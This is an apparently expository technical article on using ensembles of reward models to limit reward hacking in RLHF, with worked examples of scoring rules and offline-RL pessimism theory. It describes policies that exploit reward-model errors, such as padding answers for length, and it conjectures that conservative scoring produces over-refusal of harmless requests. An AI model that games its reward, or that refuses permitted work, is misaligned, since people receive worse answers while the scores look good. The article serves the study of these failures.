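# Conservative use of reward model ensembles: effects on reward hacking and costs to helpfulness

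## Reward models, their exploitation, and the conservative scoring rules

A reward model is a neural network that gives a language model's answer a numerical score, predicting how much people would like it. Developers train language models to earn high scores from reward models because paying people to judge every answer would cost far too much. However, the scores contain errors, and a language model that trains against them for long enough learns to exploit those errors, so its answers keep scoring well while people find them worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. One defence is to use an ensemble of several reward models trained for the same task and score each answer cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest score that any of them gives. This caution may make the language model less helpful, since the reward models' scores can differ widely on an unusual answer even when it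 is the best one available.

### Fitting a score to preferences

The raw material is usually a pair of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the example of a question about who is president of South Africa. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Nobody recorded how much better it was. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, supplies the missing quantity. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a preference depends only on the gap between two scores:

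P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. To build the reward model, developers replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible under the formula.

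The human preference data used to train reward models is noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors who ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yielded 36 pairs. These labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers whose rankings they were trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%.

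The formula uses only differences between scores, so the data don't determine the absolute level of the scores for each prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted preference. This hardly matters for a single reward model, but it becomes important when several models' scores have to be compared, as the worked example below shows.

### Optimizing against the score

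In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model in training, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to a stream of prompts, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Developers seldom let it maximize the score alone. They subtract a charge for drifting away from the starting model, and the quantity to maximize for each answer becomes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

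where π is the policy's probability of writing the answer, π₀ is the starting model's, and β sets the size of the charge. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the charge is therefore known as the KL penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained.

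The standard algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. PPO makes many small updates and clips each one, so that once an update has changed an action's probability by more than a set ratio, further change in that direction does not increase the objective. Clipping limits each step relative to a recent version of the policy, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. The PPO paper calls its clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but that pessimism applies to the size of the steps, and PPO does not adjust the reward scores for possible error.

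The exact solution of the penalized problem gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β), so an error in the score changes that probability exponentially. With β at 0.1, an answer whose score is half a point too high becomes about 150 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored answers.

Best-of-n is a simpler method, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Here too researchers measure the strength of the optimization by KL divergence, with the formula

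KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

An answer's rank can be written as a fraction u between 0 and 1, the share of the model's answers that score lower. For one random answer, u is uniformly distributed, while for the best of n answers it has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for a thousand, and each further tenfold increase adds only about 2.3.

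Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, which gives a KL of log 2, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n rises. The variable u is not uniformly distributed when single answers have high probability. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, since each is very improbable and unlikely to appear twice among n samples.

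KL is also a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect, and advised against using KL to compare methods.

### Why optimization finds the errors

Optimizing against a reward model can be unsafe even if its errors are small on average, because optimization selects the answers with the highest scores. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrated it.

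Gao and colleagues separate two effects. The first arises when the learned score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for the score then selects for quality and noise in proportion to their variances, so if the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain comes from noise. For best-of-n, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how far the winner's score can exceed its true quality, and the bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. With this kind of noise, true quality would still rise with the score, but more slowly.

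The second effect can make quality fall. As training proceeds, the policy's answers move away from those on which the reward model was trained, and patterns that held in the training data stop holding. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example: if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then earn reward by padding. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had already found a bias toward length in 2020. When labelers made small edits that both improved and shortened a summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The paper also found that light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated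 with human preference.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) use "overoptimization" for the stage at which the learned score keeps rising while true quality declines.

The KL penalty is a partial remedy. Gao and colleagues ran experiments in which a large reward model stood in for human judgement. True quality, measured this way, depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The log ratio used in the penalty can also favour bad answers. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) points out that training will sometimes sample a bad answer to which the policy gives a low probability. If that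 probability is lower than the starting model's, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. Distance from the starting model also doesn't show whether the reward model is wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that developers want the policy to move away wherever the improvement is real.

### Disagreement as a warning

The KL penalty doesn't show where the scores are unreliable, but several reward models trained on the same data might. The idea comes from general work on neural networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks (five by default) on identical data, each with different random starting weights and the examples in a different order. The combined prediction was more uncertain on inputs unlike the training data,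 because the networks fit the same examples but extrapolate differently beyond them. Giving each network its own random resample of the data to add variety made the predictions worse, since such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Coste and colleagues applied the method to reward models and reported that cautious scoring greatly reduced overoptimization in tests with a simulated human judge. Their ensemble members differ only in the random starting values of the final layer and in the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence that reward models behave as the method requires. They trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes for each of three tasks. Among models of the same size trained for the same task, accuracy on familiar data had a standard deviation of roughly one percentage point or less. They also had pairs of these models choose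 the best of 16 answers, and reported results for models that started from separate pretraining runs on two tasks. On both tasks, the two models chose different answers more than half the time.

An ensemble of full reward models multiplies the compute and memory needed for scoring. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not fit three full reward models into their PPO runs. They had the members share one large network, each with its own final layer. In one version, each member also had a small set of extra trainable weights. Sharing saves memory but limits how much the members can differ, and a mistake they all make produces no disagreement.

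### The scoring rules

An ensemble of k reward models gives each answer k scores, R₁ to R_k, which a rule must combine into one number for PPO or best-of-n.

The mean rule averages the ensemble members' scores. This evens out some of the random error, but it is not conservative because, as Coste and colleagues note, one member's large overestimate can still raise the average enough for the policy to exploit it.

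The minimum rule, also called worst-case optimization, takes the lowest of the k scores. If at least one member of the ensemble does not overrate an answer, the lowest score is not too high. The rule has no setting to tune. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that it can reduce performance because it is so conservative.

The variance penalty, also called uncertainty-weighted optimization, is the mean of the scores minus λ times their variance, where the developer chooses the weight λ. A similar rule subtracts the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, with an optional weight. Doubling the spread of the scores doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so the variance penalty grows faster with disagreement, and a value of λ that suits it on one scale of scores is wrong for another. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) compares the two and finds the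 variance form particularly effective against answers with large uncertainty.

Zhang and colleagues call the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation a lower confidence bound. A lower confidence bound is usually an estimate minus a margin for uncertainty, wide enough that the true value lies above the result with a stated probability. Pessimism means optimizing such a bound instead of the best estimate. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) shows theoretically that, with Bradley–Terry data, a policy that acts on the best estimate can fail where a pessimistic one does nearly as well as any method could. A bound based on the spread of five scores is a confidence bound only in a loose sense, because no theorem guarantees that the true value lies within one standard deviation of the mean. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty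 in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) also put the typical error in a variance estimated from five members at about 71% of its value.

### Five scores for two answers

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A receives 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Answer B receives 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The mean score is 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, and the variance is 0.004 for A and 1.004 for B.

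| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 1.500 | B |
| Minimum | 0.900 | −0.500 | A |
| Variance penalty, weight 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | tie |
| Variance penalty, weight 1 | 0.996 | 0.496 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.937 | 0.498 | A |

The variance penalty picks B at weights below 0.5 and A at weights above it. The variance here is the sum of squared deviations divided by five, as in Coste and colleagues. Some papers divide by one less than the number of members, which moves the tie to a weight of 0.4. The median, which Eisenstein and colleagues also tried, picks B by a full point, twice the mean's margin, because it doesn't depend on how low the outlying score is.

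A variance penalty can also be harsher than the minimum rule. With a penalty weight of 2, answer B scores −0.508, below the lowest score any member gave it. The penalty is exactly right when uncertainty about the reward follows a bell curve, and Hahami and colleagues trace the harshness to that assumption. Answer B's scores, four near 2 and one at −0.5, do not look much like a bell curve.

The constant that the Bradley–Terry formula leaves open can change which answer a conservative rule selects. Suppose the fifth reward model adds three points to every answer to this prompt. It fits the preference data exactly as well as before and still rates A above B by 1.5, but A's scores are now 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0, and B's are 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.5. The minimum rule switches to B, and so does the variance penalty at any weight, because A's scores now have the larger spread. Only the mean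 rule keeps its margin of half a point. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median meaningless unless the reward models share a zero point, and why they add a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average, but a single shift for all prompts does not determine the constant for each prompt.

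Assuming the scores are comparable, the fifth model's low score for B has two possible explanations, and the five scores are the same in both cases. B may be a hack that four reward models score too highly and the fifth scores correctly. Or B may be a good answer that the fifth model scores too low, in which case a conservative rule discards the better answer and the user gets A.

Whether to choose B over A depends on how likely the majority is to be right. As a rough illustration, suppose B is truly worth 2.0 if the majority is right and −0.5 if the dissenter is, while A is worth 1.0. B is then the better choice on average only if the majority is right more than 60% of the time. Taking the mean score amounts to assuming that chance is 80%, since four of the five models agree. Taking the minimum amounts to assuming it is zero, and a variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 sits almost exactly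 at the break-even point. Which rule comes closest to the true chance is an empirical question, and the answer may change during training. On ordinary answers, a lone dissenter may well be wrong. Long optimization, however, pushes the policy toward answers that most of the reward models overrate, so a dissenter should then get more weight.

### Three forms of overcaution cost

The helpfulness that a conservative rule gives up is its overcaution cost, and it can take three forms.

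In the example, the loss of helpfulness takes the form of lower answer quality, because the policy learns to write A where B would have served the user better. Researchers measure this loss by having human judges or a stronger reward model compare policies trained with and without the conservative rule. The comparison has to cover a range of training lengths, because the policy trained with the rule may look worse after a short run but better once the other policy starts to overoptimize.

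Over-refusal means declining or deflecting a harmless request. An ensemble could plausibly encourage it, because refusals tend to resemble one another, so the reward models may score them similarly but disagree more about a full answer to a delicate medical or legal question. A penalty on disagreement would then favor refusing. This mechanism is a conjecture that needs testing on harmless requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. An average quality score is a poor substitute for that test, because such requests may make up a tiny part of the test prompts and because the judges' instructions also affect how a refusal scores. For instance, the InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

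Blandness is a loss of specific, varied or original content. The penalty may cause it because, according to *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, the penalty should grow as an answer gets further from the training data, and original answers are also far from that data. Measuring blandness requires comparing many answers to the same prompt, since each may be acceptable on its own even if a hundred of them are nearly identical.

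## Theory of acting on a lower bound with fixed data

Much of the case for cautious scoring comes from the theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner must choose a policy from existing data and cannot try anything new. Training against a reward model is similar, since the preference data usually stay fixed while the policy changes. The simplest version, the offline bandit, has no prompts and only one decision. Each of several options has an unknown average reward, and the dataset holds some number of noisy observations of each. The learner picks one option, and its loss is the average reward of the best option minus that of the option it picked.

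The obvious method is to be greedy and pick the option with the highest observed average. As with reward scores, this favours options whose errors happen to be positive. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the errors. If every option is truly worth zero, the highest average will still be above zero, and it will tend to belong to an option with very few observations, because averages of few observations vary most.

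### Two options with unequal evidence

Suppose that every reward is either 0 or 1, that 1,000 observations of option A average 0.6, and that two observations of option B average 1.0. The greedy rule picks B. A pessimistic rule might subtract a margin of 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of observations. The margin is 0.032 for A and 0.707 for B, so the lower bounds are 0.568 and 0.293, and the rule picks A. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that the chance of an option's true average lying below its lower bound is at most e^(−2), or about 14%.

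If B is truly worth 0.3, it had a 9% chance of producing two successes, and acting on the lower bound saves the learner 0.3 on every use. If B is worth 0.9, the same rule loses 0.3 on every use, and the loss is permanent because the learner never collects the further observations of B that would correct the mistake.

Two successes are more likely from a good option than from a bad one. Suppose that a share q of rarely observed options are worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0.3. After two successes, the odds that B is good are 9q to (1 − q). B is then the better choice on average if q exceeds 10%, so the lower bound helps on average only if q is below 10%.

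The greedy rule is more likely to reject A when there are more options. With 100 options worth 0.3, each observed twice, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 99.99%. The greedy rule would almost certainly choose one of them over A, while the pessimistic rule would keep A. A language model can write an enormous number of answers to a prompt, and the preference data contain almost none of them, so choosing an answer is more like this example than like choosing between two options.

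### What the lower bound guarantees

The basic guarantee has a short proof. Suppose the margins are wide enough that every option's estimate lies within its margin b of the truth. Let p be the option with the highest lower bound and let a* be the best option. Then

value(p) ≥ estimate(p) − b(p) ≥ estimate(a*) − b(a*) ≥ value(a*) − 2b(a*)

The middle step holds because p has the highest lower bound, and the outer steps hold because the estimates lie within their margins. The pessimistic rule's loss is therefore at most twice the margin of the best option. By the same reasoning, the greedy rule's loss is at most the margin of the best option plus the margin of the option it picks, which can be very large. In the example, if the margins hold and A is the better option, the pessimistic rule loses at most 0.063. If B is better, the bound is 1.41, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1.

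Jin and colleagues extend the guarantee to tasks with a sequence of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each action in each situation and subtracting a margin before it chooses. The loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path that the best policy would take. Poor data about other paths don't weaken this guarantee, even though the learner doesn't know in advance which path is best. When rewards and transitions are linear in a known set of features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on theirs in the worst case, relative to the uncertainty along the best path, except by factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

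These results require margins that, with high probability, exceed the estimation error for every situation and action at once. Jin and colleagues construct such margins for linear problems. The spread of an ensemble's scores is not such a margin, and when the reward models share an error, the first step of the proof fails.

### Coverage of one good policy

Earlier theory often assumed that the data covered everything any policy might do. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) assumes only that the data cover what the best policy would do. Its coverage coefficient C* is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of the pair's frequency under the best policy to its frequency in the data. In the bandit problem, C* is 1 divided by the best option's share of the observations, so it equals 1 when the data contain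 only the best option.

With N observations in total, the pessimistic rule's expected loss is at most of order √(C*/N), apart from logarithmic factors. Since N/C* is roughly the number of observations of the best option, this bound has the same 1/√n form as the margin. In the example, C* is 1.002 if A is best and 501 if B is best.

The greedy rule can fail even when the data cover the best option very well. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem in which the best option always gives a reward of 0.5, while many rarely observed options give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If a rare option was tried once and gave 1, its observed average is 1, so the greedy rule prefers it to the best option. They prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more observations, there is a problem in which the best option supplies over 90% of the data and the greedy rule still falls short of that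 option's reward by almost 0.3 on average.

The guarantee also holds relative to any other policy that the data cover. A pessimistic learner therefore does about as well as the best policy that is well represented in its data, but it may miss a better policy that the data cover poorly. For a language model, the better policy could involve an unusually good kind of answer that annotators never compared with anything, and theory predicts overcaution to reduce helpfulness in such cases.

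The lower bound is also not always the best rule when coverage is good. If the best option makes up more than half of the data, choosing the most frequent option gives a loss that shrinks exponentially with N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the margin is optimal both in that case and when coverage is poorer. In problems with two or more contexts, which correspond to prompts, the lower bound is optimal at every level of coverage, up to logarithmic factors. However, the bound on the loss grows with the number of contexts because the method learns about each one separately, so a useful guarantee for a language model has to assume that what is learned from one prompt carries over to others.

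### When pessimism is no better than optimism

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenged the idea that pessimism is the optimal way to use fixed data in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They studied rules that score each option by its observed average plus α/√n. The rule is pessimistic if α is negative, greedy if it is zero, and optimistic if it is positive. The rule in the example uses α = −1. An optimistic rule with α = 1 would score B at 1.707 and A at 0.632.

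The criterion is the worst expected loss over all possible reward distributions, with the number of observations of each option held fixed. By this criterion, all the rules are equally good up to a logarithmic factor, as long as α stays within the usual range for a confidence bound. The worst-case loss is of order one over the square root of the smallest count, and no rule can improve on that order. The example shows why the rules perform similarly. The greedy and optimistic rules do badly if B is a poor option whose observed rewards happened to be high, and the pessimistic rule does badly if B really is the better option. With only two observations of B, the largest possible losses are of similar size.

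This doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, because they take the worst case over a smaller set of problems. They assume that the best option makes up at least 1/C* of the data. If C* is 2, the best option must make up at least half the data, which rules out every problem where B, with 0.2% of the observations, is best. Those are the problems where pessimism loses. Pessimism's advantage in their theory therefore comes from assuming that the data contain plenty of examples of good behaviour.

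Xiao and colleagues also tried a stricter criterion, which compares a rule's loss on each problem with the lowest loss achieved there by any rule whose worst case is near-optimal. No rule stays within a constant factor of this benchmark on every problem. They describe this result as arbitrarily larger regret, their term for loss, but only the ratio grows without limit. In the problems they use for the proof, the losses shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

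A third criterion does favour pessimism. It divides the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if one already knew which option was best. The pessimistic rule's ratio then grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the amount of data. For some sequences of datasets, the ratios for the greedy and optimistic rules exceed that rate by an arbitrarily large factor. The criterion gives a loss little weight when the data are uninformative about the best option and much more when they are informative. Someone who minds missing a good option just as much when it is unfamiliar has no reason to accept that weighting.

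Xiao and colleagues also compared the rules in simulations. With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each won on half of the problems. With more options, of which a random subset was well observed, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule was best quickly approached 100%. An optimistic rule wins mainly when the data cover the bad options and neglect the good ones, which is unlikely if coverage is random and there are many options. Preference data don't cover answers at random, though, because the answers come from existing language models. A kind of answer that those models seldom write will be rare in the data, however good it is.

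### From rewards to preferences

Learning reward models from comparisons adds a further difficulty. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* analyses the case in which the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer, much like a reward model with only the final layer trainable. As data accumulate, maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit the preferences, becomes accurate in the directions in which the compared answers' features differ. It may remain badly wrong in directions that the comparisons hardly test.

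A single lucky comparison can mislead a greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that is truly one point worse than its rival wins 27% of the time. If it wins the only comparison in which it appears, and nothing else in the data affects its estimated score, the fit keeps improving as the estimated gap widens. Maximum likelihood then places the worse answer as far ahead as the limits on the scores allow, and the greedy policy chooses it.

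The paper's remedy is pessimistic maximum likelihood. It keeps every set of weights within a certain distance of the estimate, measuring distance so that well-tested directions allow little movement and poorly tested ones allow a lot. It values each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these sets gives it, and selects the policy with the highest such value. In symbols, the value is

estimated reward − f × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ − v)‖

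where φ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, Σ records how the features differed in the compared pairs, λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and f shrinks roughly as √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons. One set of weights has to serve for all prompts. The minimum rule for ensembles takes a separate minimum for each answer, which can only give the same total or a lower one.

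Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, and the reference vector v removes that constant. Suppose two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second weight, so the uncertainty about either answer's absolute score has no limit. Subtracting one answer's features from the other's removes the first weight, which leaves little uncertainty about the difference in score. The paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data as v, so that the penalty measures uncertainty relative to a typical answer.

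For one problem with four possible answers, the paper proves that the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons n, while the pessimistic policy's loss falls as 1/√n. More data therefore do not always correct the greedy policy's errors, but the example does not show that ordinary reward models often have this problem. The general guarantee for the pessimistic policy again requires the data to cover the best policy. Its constant also grows exponentially with the largest score the model allows, because a comparison between answers with very different scores nearly always comes out the same way and so reveals little about the size of the gap.

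The exact method is impractical when the reward model is a neural network with all its weights trainable. The paper offers its analysis as a rationale for the KL penalty OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which raises the question of whether such a penalty already has the same effect as pessimism.

### What a KL penalty changes

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that with a KL penalty the plain estimate can be enough. Their "greedy" policy applies the e^(score/β) formula for the penalized problem to the estimated scores, with no correction for uncertainty, so it doesn't always give the highest-scoring answer. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1. An answer that the starting model almost never gives therefore stays rare even if the reward model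 badly overrates it. For the same reason, data that cover the starting model also cover every policy that could be optimal.

The KL penalty also reduces the loss that estimation errors cause. Under the penalized objective, the loss depends on the square of the estimation error, because small changes to a policy near the optimum hardly alter its value. The number of comparisons needed to bring the loss below ε is therefore proportional to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the pessimistic method without a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues note that earlier work had reached the 1/ε rate with pessimism, but with much more computation. Adding pessimism to the KL penalty doesn't improve this rate.

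The result weakens quickly as the penalty becomes lighter. The number of comparisons the theorem requires is proportional to e^(2/β)/β, so lowering β from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that number by about 660 million. This is only an upper bound, and far fewer comparisons may be enough, but the theorem gives no practical assurance when β is 0.1.

In the two-option example, suppose the starting model chooses A and B in the same proportions as the data, so B has a probability of 0.2%. The table gives the probability of B after optimization. The scores for A and B are 0.6 and 1.0 with the plain estimate, and 0.568 and 0.293 with the lower bound.

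| β | Plain estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 85.6% | less than 0.001% |

With a β of 1, the two methods give nearly the same policy, so pessimism has little effect, good or bad. With a β of 0.05, they give opposite policies. If B is truly worth 0.3, using the plain estimate yields an average reward of 0.34 and using the lower bound yields 0.6. If B is truly worth 0.9, the figures are 0.86 and 0.6. A light penalty thus increases both how much pessimism can help and how much it can hurt. In the formula of Hahami and colleagues, the correction for uncertainty likewise vanishes under a heavy KL penalty if one coefficient controls both.

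Wu and colleagues make other assumptions that limit what the theorem implies for reward hacking. The true reward function must be one of a finite set of candidates that the learner considers, although they say that standard arguments extend the result to infinite sets. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a reward model that cannot represent what people want, and neither does the guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood. The theorem also compares the learned policy with the best policy under the same KL penalty. A heavy penalty may keep even that policy close to a mediocre starting model, and the improvement this prevents doesn't count as a loss. Their experiments are a weak test of the offline claim, because they used six fixed options, a β of 1 and a learner that kept collecting new preferences, and compared it with optimistic methods.

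An average loss also doesn't measure the risk of making the model worse than it was. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, studied a policy that is penalised more for changing the probability of an answer when the variance of the answer's score is high. They proved that this policy is no more likely to end up worse than the starting policy than one that ignores the variance. In an example with three options, the chance of ending up worse fell from 39% to 0.15%. The proof assumes that the errors are normally distributed and independent across answers, which excludes a bias towards a whole class of answers, such as long ones. It also assumes that the cautious policy can move no further from the starting policy than the ordinary policy can, which limits its gains. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary policy may achieve a higher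 reward when the estimated rewards are close to the truth.

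## Mathematics of combining several reward models

In the theory of offline reinforcement learning, the margin subtracted from each estimate depends on how much data supports it. An ensemble provides only a few scores for each answer, which the mean rule, the minimum rule and the variance penalty each combine into one number. Hahami and colleagues derived a formula that contains all three of these seemingly unrelated rules and shows what each assumes about the scores.

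### One formula for three rules

The derivation treats the reward for an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values. For an ensemble of k reward models, p can give each member's score a probability of 1/k. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays a charge of β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

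minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p)

Let C be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p(r) e^(−r/β) / C, which shifts probability towards the low scores. Writing out the KL divergence of any Q from Q* gives

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) = −β log C + β KL(Q‖Q*)

The last term is never negative and is zero only if Q equals Q*. The adversary therefore chooses Q*, and the effective reward is

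−β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

Its name in mathematical finance is the entropic risk measure.

When β is very large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, and the formula reduces to the average score. The penalty for changing p is then so large that the adversary leaves p unchanged, which gives the mean rule. When β is very small, the exponential for the lowest score, m, dominates the average. The sum of the k exponentials lies between e^(−m/β) and k times that amount, so the effective reward lies between m and m + β log k. As β approaches zero, the effective reward approaches m, which gives the minimum rule.

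When p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), so the effective reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with a weight of 1/(2β). For other distributions, the formula has further terms, beginning with κ₃/(6β²). Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores are far below the rest.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the penalty on the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy, so developers have one fewer setting to tune. They call this a simplification because the two penalties serve different purposes. Sharing β can also make the combined score very conservative. With β at 0.1, the variance penalty has a weight of 5, and the full formula for five members never exceeds the lowest score by more than 0.16.

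The mathematics doesn't require assuming an adversary. A developer who trusted p and wanted the highest average reward would use the mean rule, because a policy's average reward depends on each answer's reward distribution only through its mean. Hahami and colleagues use a Bayesian argument to derive an optimistic version, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], in which uncertainty raises an answer's score. The case for the pessimistic version is that optimization selects for overrated answers, so p is probably too favourable for the answers that training ends up with. But the adversary can only shift weight among scores that some ensemble member gave, so the formula still overrates an answer if every member does.

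### The formula applied to five scores

In the earlier example, answer A received scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and answer B received 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and −0.5. The table compares the full formula with the Gaussian form.

| β | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, Gaussian form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.447 | 1.450 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.825 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.291 | 0.496 |
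| 0.25 | 0.992 | −0.098 | −0.508 |
| 0.1 | 0.980 | −0.339 | −3.520 |

When β is below about 0.25, the Gaussian form gives B a value below −0.5, the lowest of its five scores. No distribution over those scores can produce a value that low, because its average is at least −0.5 and the adversary's penalty can only add to the total. The Gaussian form goes lower because a bell curve's tail extends below any score, and a small β lets the adversary move far into that tail.

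For β above about 0.35, the Gaussian form makes the opposite error and penalizes B too little, because it omits the κ₃ term, which would lower B's score for its skew. As β falls, the full formula switches from B to A at about 1.3, while the Gaussian form switches at 1. So when one reward model scores an answer much lower than the others do, the variance penalty may be too mild or too harsh, depending on the penalty's weight.

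The variance is also hard to estimate. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), which gives the 71% quoted earlier for five members. It falls to 47% with ten members, and reducing it to 10% would take about 200. If two answers both have a true variance of 1, then with five members and a weight of 1, chance alone will typically make their penalties differ by about a point. Optimization will then tend to favour answers whose scores happen to be close together, much as it favours answers whose scores happen to be too high.

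Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian form as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give even less information about the rest of the distribution's shape. The full formula's estimate from a few members is also too high on average, and when β is small, a single low score can dominate it.

### Ensemble size and the minimum rule

The minimum rule has no weight to tune, but the number of members has much the same effect. Adding a member can lower the minimum and can never raise it. If the members' scores for an answer are independent draws from a bell curve, the distance from the mean to the expected minimum is

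k ∫ x Φ(x)^(k−1) φ(x) dx

standard deviations, where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general version of this integral. For three members it equals 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. A table from the University of Washington puts it at 1.16 for five members and 1.54 for ten. After that it grows slowly, reaching about 2.5 for a hundred.

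*Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) uses an approximation to these values to interpret the minimum as a lower confidence bound. On average, the minimum equals the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation that depends on the size of the ensemble.

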